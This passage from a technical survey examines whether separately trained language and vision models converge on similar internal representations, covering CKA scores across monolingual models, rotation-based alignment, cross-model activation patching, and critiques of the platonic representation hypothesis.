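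### Nine languages, nine models

Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested convergence between monolingual models in more ways than the earlier work did. Most of their experiments use Goldfish models, which are small next-token predictors each trained on text in one language. The main comparison covers nine models, one each for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. All nine have the same architecture, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, but separate vocabularies. Each was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted for how much information different languages convey in the same number of bytes.

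The researchers gave the models translated sentences and computed CKA for all 36 pairs of languages. As a control, they shuffled the sentences in one language so that none was paired with its translation. The table gives the average for the last layer on one collection of sentences.

| What each vector represents | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, averaging all its tokens equally | 0.72 | 0.15 |
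| A sentence, giving later tokens more weight | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A single word in its sentence | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Giving later tokens more weight makes sense for these models because each token's representation can use only the text before it, so later representations contain more information about the sentence.

A sentence and its translation also tend to have similar lengths and contain the same numbers. Shuffling removes these similarities along with the shared meaning, so the sentence scores may partly reflect length and numbers. Sentence length is less likely to explain the word scores, which were lower but still far above their control.

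Zhou and colleagues also compared the English model with models of Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic. The scores for translations were 0.39 to 0.58 higher than the shuffled scores, so the similarity extends to languages with less text and to languages unrelated to English.

### What makes two models more alike

CKA rose steadily as the researchers increased the training text from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models for the two larger amounts also had about three times as many parameters, so the step from 10 to 100 megabytes changed both the model size and the amount of text, while the other two steps changed only the amount of text. The result agrees with what Vulić and colleagues found for word vectors and with Huh and colleagues' prediction that better models should be more alike.

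CKA was lower when the two languages' grammars differed more, with a correlation of −0.64 between CKA and syntactic distance. It was also lower when the two models were worse at predicting text in their own languages, with a correlation of −0.43. Differences in the languages' sounds had no clear relationship with CKA, as we would expect for models that learn only from text.

These correlations are less certain than they would be if the 36 results were independent. Each model appears in eight of the pairs, so one unusual model could affect all eight. This is a version of Galton's problem. The languages with similar grammars are also often related or spoken near one another, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of grammar, shared ancestry and proximity.

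If grammar matters, the similarity is weaker evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis. English and Japanese speakers live in the same world, so a representation determined only by that world should not depend on how their grammars differ. The geometry probably reflects both the events people write about and how each language describes them. Consistent with this, an English model trained on 1,000 megabytes of text resembled an English model trained on 100 megabytes more than it resembled a model of any other language.

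### Models from different research groups

The Goldfish models might agree because they have the same design and training procedure. To test this, the researchers compared five larger models, each from a different group: Pythia for English, Zh-Pythia for Chinese, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. Each has between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they differ in vocabulary, training data and, in most cases, architectural details.

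The average CKA was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences, close to the results for the Goldfish models. Scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.61 for Chinese and Polish to 0.84 for English and Portuguese, and all ten were far above their controls. Two models can therefore have similar geometry even if their training procedures differ.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the English Goldfish model with a small version of Pythia that has the same number of layers. These two English models agreed well in their first and last layers but less well in the middle, while the Goldfish models for different languages agreed about equally at every depth. Some of the Goldfish models' agreement in the middle layers may therefore come from their common design. This is a reason for caution, because concept sharing inside multilingual models is usually strongest in those layers.

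### One rotation

For each pair of Goldfish models, the researchers collected about 5,000 translated sentences, fitted a Procrustes rotation on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They also tried two more flexible maps: an affine map, which can stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it, and a small neural network.

| Map | Correct translation nearest (%) | The same, with the fitting sentences added to the search (%) | Average squared error |
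|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7 | 77.5 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4 | 66.3 | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9 | 64.3 | 0.456 |

The flexible maps produced vectors closer to the second model's, but the rotation was better at finding translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the flexible maps reduced the distance by changing the angles between sentence vectors, which the search for translations depends on.

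This is stronger evidence of convergence than the success of the trained linear maps in the previous section, because a rotation can line up two models' representations of new sentences only if the models already arrange them similarly.

The middle layers gave even better results than the last one. At the best layer, with the harder search, the rotation found the correct translation 98.1 per cent of the time for English and French, 97.7 per cent for English and Chinese, and 92.2 per cent for English and Arabic.

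Despite these high success rates, the rotated vectors were far from their targets. At layer 8, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the remaining error was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target vectors. A search can still succeed because the correct sentence only needs to be closer than the alternatives.

Most of the error lay outside the directions in which the second model's representations varied most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two models match along the main directions and differ along many minor ones. They suggest that the minor directions may not matter much to the model's behavior, but they did not test this by removing them. Rare facts or fine distinctions could depend on some of these minor directions.

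### Moving a capital city between models

To test whether a second model can use the rotated representations, the researchers turned to activation patching. Suppose we want to move the concept of Italy from the English model to the German one. The procedure is:

1. Give the English model "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations at the last token of "Italy" in every layer.
2. Rotate each saved vector into the German model's coordinates, using the rotation already fitted for that layer.
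3. Give the German model "Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist", meaning "The capital of Japan is".
4. At the last token of "Japan", replace the German model's activations with the rotated ones, from a chosen layer through to the last.
5. Check whether the probability of "Rom", the German for Rome, is higher than it was without the replacement.

The German model never receives the word "Italy" or its German equivalent. Its later layers also have to carry the information from the country's position to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The researchers fitted the rotations on representations of whole sentences, so applying them to a country name mid-sentence was a new use.

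Thirty countries give 870 pairs of a donor country and a different target country. Zhou and colleagues tested every pair with the English model as the source and the German, French, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model as the target. The rotated activations raised the probability of the donor country's capital in 66 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the language. Moving an activation between two prompts in the same model, which needs no rotation, raised it in 76 to 98 per cent of cases, a rough upper limit for the method. Random vectors with the same mean and spread as the English activations raised it about half the time.

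The intervention would count as a success even if the probability of "Rom" rose only from 1 to 2 per cent and "Tokio" remained the most likely answer, although the researchers describe it as flipping the German model's answer. They also chose the starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, using the same results from which they calculated the success rates, which probably made those rates somewhat too high. When the starting layer was fixed in advance for all the relations in the next table, the success rate for German was 79.7 per cent instead of 85.

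The table shows the results for seven kinds of fact, moving from English to German with that fixed starting layer.

| Fact | Cases | Within the German model (%) | Rotated from English (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City's country | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Country's continent | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Landmark's city | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
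| Work's author | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work's composer | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Invention's inventor | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

50 per cent is not the right baseline for every kind of fact. For continents, the success rate was 53 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random vectors. The advantage over random vectors is clear for the four kinds of fact with the most cases. The results for works and inventions are less reliable because there were few cases, and in two rows the rotated activations did better than the supposed upper limit.

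A random vector does not rule out the possibility that the rotated activation carries only the information that the prompt concerns some country other than Japan. The probability of "Tokio" would then fall, and the probabilities of Rome, Madrid and many other capitals would rise. The experiment would count this as a success for "Rom" even though the German model had received no information specific to Italy.

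A better control would insert the rotated activation for a third country, such as Spain, and check that "Rom" rises less than it does with the activation for Italy. The rotation probably preserves some specific meaning, given the high rates of sentence retrieval, but those rates come from a different test. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the affine map raised the donor's capital more than the target's own, and excluded that map because it generally did not. They did not require the rotation to pass this stricter test when calculating its published success rates.

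### How far these results apply

The monolingual models might have learned about other languages from stray text in their training data. To check, the researchers ran a language-identification program on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus. In the eight non-English languages of the main comparison, at most 0.1 per cent of the lines were in English. At that rate, a 1,000-megabyte corpus would contain about 1 megabyte of English, less than the smallest amount on which they trained any model, so contamination on that scale is unlikely to explain the results. The share of English was higher for some of the four additional languages, reaching 1.5 per cent for Swahili.

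The check did not cover the five larger models, and at least one of them, Minerva, was trained on English as well as Italian. The result does not depend on Minerva, because CKA was between 0.69 and 0.84 among the English, Chinese and Portuguese models alone.

Identifying the language of each line also cannot show whether two corpora contain translations of the same documents or reports of the same events. Models trained on such corpora could agree partly because they learned from the same content.

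Six of the nine languages in the main comparison are Indo-European, and the researchers tested rotations and patching only among those nine, so they have little evidence about how well a rotation works between languages such as Swahili and Japanese. All the models are transformers with at most 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The effect of training data suggests that larger models may agree more, but truly monolingual models of that size are hard to find. Testing models with a very different architecture would better show whether convergence depends on the transformer design.

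Fitting the rotations required thousands of translated sentences. The researchers tested the rotations on other sentences, so the results are still evidence of convergence. But the models' geometry may not be similar enough to find the correct rotation without translations. For word vectors, Søgaard and colleagues found that the geometry was similar enough for English and Spanish but usually not for English and Finnish. Zhou and colleagues did not try methods without translations.

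### What joint training adds

Separately trained models can have similar geometry, as seen between monolingual BERT models, between Goldfish models and between larger models from different groups. But searching a French model for the counterpart of an English sentence almost never succeeds unless a rotation first aligns the two models' representations. Joint training most clearly contributes a common coordinate system, which lets the same later weights process both languages. A bilingual model can then apply what it learned from an English task to French text without a fitted map between the two languages.

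Zhou and colleagues used about 4,000 translated sentences to fit each rotation. A joint model can develop compatible coordinates with few or no translations, but it sometimes fails to, as in the experiments with cloned languages.

Joint training also adds some similarity in the geometry. Wu, Conneau and colleagues found that it slightly increased CKA, mainly for closely related languages, and improved transfer on tasks involving names. Ormazabal and colleagues found a much larger effect for Finnish when joint training included matched translations. In *Cross-lingual Alignment vs Joint Training*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2019) compared joint and separate training on several tasks and found that the better choice depended on the task.

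No one has yet precisely estimated how much of the similarity inside a modern multilingual model would have arisen without joint training. Zhou and colleagues compared monolingual models only with one another, and the direct comparisons with joint models used older word vectors and small BERT models. In preliminary work, Zhou and colleagues connected two Goldfish models into a bilingual system that performed nearly as well as a jointly trained one. A fuller test would train joint and monolingual versions of the same model on the same text, then compare their geometry, retrieval and patching results, with and without a rotation.

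## Surveys of separately trained models and the controls they need

The monolingual comparisons involve fairly small text models. Other researchers have compared dozens of larger networks, and some of their comparisons pair an image-only network with a text-only one. These surveys are the best-known evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis. They are better evidence of convergence than concept sharing inside one network is, but only if their scores measure real agreement and the networks' training had little in common. Recent studies raise doubts about both conditions.

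### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could do well on a standard visual benchmark, then measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The models in the most capable group arranged the photographs most similarly.

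They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They again measured neighbour overlap, this time between each image's ten nearest images in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better and for better vision models.

The overlap itself was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 on this test for the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a text model with 3 billion parameters. This means that, on average, about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched. The score is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but the two networks are far from having the same representation. The case for convergence therefore depends mainly on the upward trend.

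### How unrelated networks can score highly

To interpret a similarity score, we need to know what score two unrelated networks would get. For CKA, that score can be very high. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors of 8,192 numbers each. The CKA between the two sets was 0.976.

This happens because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. Each set's table of inner products has large values on the diagonal, where each vector meets itself, and relatively small values everywhere else. CKA compares the two tables, which look alike. For n random vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, the average score is approximately

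d / (d + n)

which gives 0.976 here. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but wider networks still tend to have higher ones. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the diagonal and corrects for the finite number of inputs, gave the random vectors a score of 0.001.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that depth can also inflate the results. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance results will usually exceed the highest of 144. Because more capable models are often wider and deeper, their scores could rise even if their representations were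 no more alike.

Neighbour overlap is less vulnerable because its chance level for one pair of layers does not depend on the width of the network. That level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure is:

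1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, using the correct image-caption pairs, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 200.
4. Put the real result and the 200 shuffled results in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold c. At most 5 per cent of the results exceed it.
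5. Convert the real result T into a calibrated score:

calibrated score = (T − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if T is below c

Shuffling removes any real correspondence between images and captions but doesn't change the width, depth or internal geometry of either network, so the threshold shows how high a score those properties can produce by themselves. Perfect agreement still scores 1. Zhou and colleagues used shuffled sentences for a similar purpose with monolingual models.

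Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability. Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two sets of vectors after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

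| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one because matching geometry guarantees matching neighbours, but not the reverse.

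The 204 pairs come from only 29 models, and the language models belong to three families. This is Galton's problem again, so the results amount to far fewer than 204 independent tests.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion about overall geometry. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer's activations vary along. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level tend to determine the threshold, even though the networks may agree best at quite different layers.

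Suppose a small language model scores 0.40 against a vision model, with a threshold of 0.25, and a larger one scores 0.50, with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the larger model now appears to agree less with the vision model. If the larger model's high threshold comes from a layer that contributed nothing to its score of 0.50, this reversal is weak evidence about convergence.

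Shi and colleagues found such changes in real models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model. A value of 1 means this CKA rose with every increase in size.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

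When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction in all four families. Calibration also hardly affected the trends for debiased CKA.

Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a reliable trend. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limit extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues did not limit extreme values, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

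Calibration is still a good way to test whether two networks agree more than chance would predict. It is less reliable for ranking networks by how much they agree, and the claim that agreement rises with capability depends on such rankings.

### Neighbours, trees and directions

Neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all inputs and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. It measures the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every input. This score covers the whole dataset without comparing distances.

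After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then reduced the weight of a shared link when the two networks disagreed about its length. At one strict setting, a 1 per cent difference removed about 63 per cent of a link's weight, and less than 6 per cent of the agreement remained for both neighbours and trees. Such a strict rule would lower the scores in any case, but the rise with model size also became weaker. They conclude that networks converge much more on which inputs are related, locally and globally, than on how far apart those inputs are.

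The claim about global relations is doubtful because overlap between minimum spanning trees is mostly another measure of agreement about nearest neighbours. If all the distances differ, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree. The other shared links were usually more common than chance would predict, but their number did not clearly increase with model size.

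*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence about the overall arrangement. The researchers reduced each network's representations to their main directions of variation, gave those directions equal weight, and rotated one network's coordinates to fit another's. They then tested whether the step from one input's representation to another's pointed the same way in both networks, using inputs not used to fit the rotation.

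Across 44 models, the average cosine between corresponding steps was 0.73 for pairs of language models, 0.45 for pairs of vision models and 0.31 for a language model paired with a vision model. It was near zero for untrained networks. The two inputs in a step can be far apart, so this agreement is not limited to nearby inputs.

Shang and colleagues argue that models share directions more than positions, because the vectors for the same input had lower cosines than the directions did. But subtracting one vector from another to get a direction cancels the network's average vector, which their measure of position retains. Part of the difference may come from those averages.

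### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a set of 1,024 inputs, so even neighbour overlap may detect only broad categories. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles. Among millions of captioned pictures, its nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption that names the same make, so the two can differ even though both are sensible.

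Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries and searched much larger collections for their nearest neighbours. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pairs. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

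When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Stronger language models also agreed more with DINOv2 under that rule, but this trend disappeared with ten neighbours among a million pairs. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are therefore fairly coarse.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it as the collection grows. This explains the fall but does not show that the models agree at the finer scale. In their own experiment, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 when they increased the test set from 256 to 16,384 images. The overlap between copies of a language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed, so two networks can agree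 at a fine scale, although vision and language models mostly do not.

Missing detail in the captions could account for this. To check, Koepke and colleagues gave photographs machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement increased with caption length but stopped increasing somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then correlated the distances between all pairs of photographs in the vision model with the distances between their captions in the language model. This correlation was 51 to 58 per cent of the one between two vision models. CKA, which depends mostly on the few largest directions of variation, reached 83 to 92 per cent of its level for two vision models.

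Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, doubted that a catalogue could replace a visit to the museum. Their result supports that doubt for current models. Detailed descriptions bring text closer to images, but text and image models still organise the details differently.

The upward trend may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 55 language models, many newer than those in the 2024 survey. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models agreed with DINOv2 less than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. However, the vision models did not improve along with the language models, which may have limited how much agreement could rise.

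The monolingual results may also weaken with scale, though probably less. Zhou and colleagues found somewhat fewer translations with their rotations when they searched more sentences.

### Untrained networks

Networks with similar architectures may resemble each other before they learn anything. Researchers have tested this by comparing language models whose weights are still random. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that these untrained models were more alike than trained ones, and argued that much of the observed convergence comes from architecture. Tang and colleagues found instead that training made models more alike.

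| | Usama and Chang | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 7, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Inputs | 800 problems from four benchmarks | 200 questions from one benchmark |
| Score | CKA, with no correction for bias reported | Debiased CKA |
| Average for untrained models | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| Average for trained models | 0.612 | 0.69 |

Bias in CKA probably explains part of the conflict. With at most 800 inputs and thousands of dimensions, ordinary CKA can be high for unrelated vectors. This bias could be larger in untrained networks if training concentrates the activations along fewer directions. But Usama and Chang also found more neighbour overlap between untrained models (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435). Bias in CKA cannot explain that difference, since the chance level for neighbour overlap was below 0.01.

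The inputs may also matter. Even with random weights, a network's activations depend on which words a prompt contains and how long it is. Usama and Chang's problems included arithmetic, science questions and everyday situations, so any two untrained networks might separate them by their wording. Tang and colleagues' questions all came from one benchmark and probably differed less in wording and length. Neither group tested this explanation by giving untrained networks both sets of inputs.

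The choice of layers may also account for part of the gap between trained and untrained models. Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They do not state which layers produced the average of 0.612.

Even if untrained networks score high on similarity, trained networks may be similar for a different reason. Training could replace similarity based on wording with similarity based on meaning. If architecture alone explained the similarity between trained networks, a trained and an untrained network should score about as high as two trained networks do. They scored lower in Wu, Conneau and colleagues' BERT experiments, so training contributed to the similarity there.

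Another result from Usama and Chang fits the platonic hypothesis poorly. Their trained models agreed more on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. If agreement came mainly from representing the world accurately, we would expect the models to agree more on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang suggest that harder problems make a model spread its attention more evenly over the prompt, which would make different models' activations more alike.

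### Shared data and tasks

Two trained networks may also agree because they learned from the same documents. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi models all learned partly from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM models also learned from Wikipedia and books.

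Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small networks and varying how many training examples they had in common, from none to all. In image classifiers and small language models, CKA generally rose with the overlap, even on images and text from collections that neither network had seen. Results were less consistent for an image-compressing network.

They then varied the task while keeping the data the same. Each picture in a new dataset had a shape, a digit and a colour. In one condition, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other conditions, the two sets of labels shared one of these attributes, or all three. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike.

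The tasks also became harder, going from 8 or 10 possible labels to 800. The increase may therefore be partly due to harder tasks leaving fewer workable representations, as Huh and colleagues proposed. But Li and colleagues also found that CKA followed the amount of overlap most closely when the networks shared both data and tasks, as large language models usually do.

These networks were small, and the two in each pair had the same architecture. The experiments did not test the effects of a shared tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) or of training on another model's outputs. Shang and colleagues provide some evidence about imitation. When they trained a vision model to reproduce the similarities that CLIP assigns to pairs of images, the cosine between the two models' steps in the deep layers rose from 0.48 to 0.74. Training on text that another model wrote is a less direct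 form of imitation and might have a weaker effect.

Similarity scores cannot reliably distinguish such inheritance from convergence. Tang and colleagues compared models from seven families with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. Debiased CKA averaged 0.80 between a model and its instruction-following version and 0.65 between models from different families, but the two ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B than to its instruction-following version.

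The largest models probably cannot be completely independent of one another. They need so much text that their developers draw on the same parts of the web, and even different documents often contain copied text or describe the same events. The test also requires some overlap in subject matter, because two networks can form similar concepts of dogs only if both have learned from data about dogs. A good comparison should therefore minimise shared documents and design choices while keeping the subjects related.

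### Degrees of independence

The available comparisons form a rough ranking, from the least independent to the most.

| Comparison | What the two sides have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two languages in one network | Nearly all weights and the whole training run | Most tokens and documents |
| A model and its fine-tuned version | Starting weights and most of the training | The last stage of training |
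| Two training runs of one design | Data, task, architecture and tokeniser | Initial random weights |
| General language models from different developers | Task, much web data and broad architecture | Weights and details of training |
| Monolingual models with one design | Task, architecture and many subjects | Weights, vocabulary and nearly all documents |
| Monolingual models from different developers | Task, broad architecture and many subjects | The same, and the training procedure |
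| An image-only model and a text-only model | Many subjects, some web sources and often a transformer | Weights, task and kind of data |

Comparisons between a vision model and a language model can differ in how independent the two models are. CLIP learned from captioned images, so its agreement with a language model belongs higher in the table than DINOv2's, which learned from images alone. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed more with language models than other vision models did, and that this advantage shrank after further training to classify photographs. But by Shang and colleagues' measure, an image-only model from the DINO family agreed with Llama 3 almost as much as CLIP did (0.306 compared with 0.311), so captions cannot explain all the agreement between vision and language models.

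Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap at three levels of this ranking as the test set grew. The overlap hardly fell between training runs of one language model, fell moderately between different vision models, and fell fastest between vision and language models, though still more slowly than chance. Agreement therefore persists when networks have less in common, but it becomes coarser. The most independent pairs also process different kinds of data, so this result does not show how much of the loss comes from independence itself.

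Shared data and design weaken the evidence from separate models, but it remains stronger than the evidence from one network. In the earlier illustration, separate models had a 0.20 probability of aligning if networks did not generally converge. Suppose common documents and design raise that to 0.60. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4.5 to 1.5, and observing alignment raises the probability of convergence from 0.50 to only 0.60, instead of 0.82. Observing sharing inside a multilingual model raised it to 0.53.

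The figure can be lower than 0.60 for monolingual models from different developers and for pairs of image-only and text-only models, because they share fewer influences. The monolingual models agree more closely than the image and text models do, but they all learned to predict text and most have similar architectures. Image and text models differ more in how they learned, and so far they agree mainly on broad categories.
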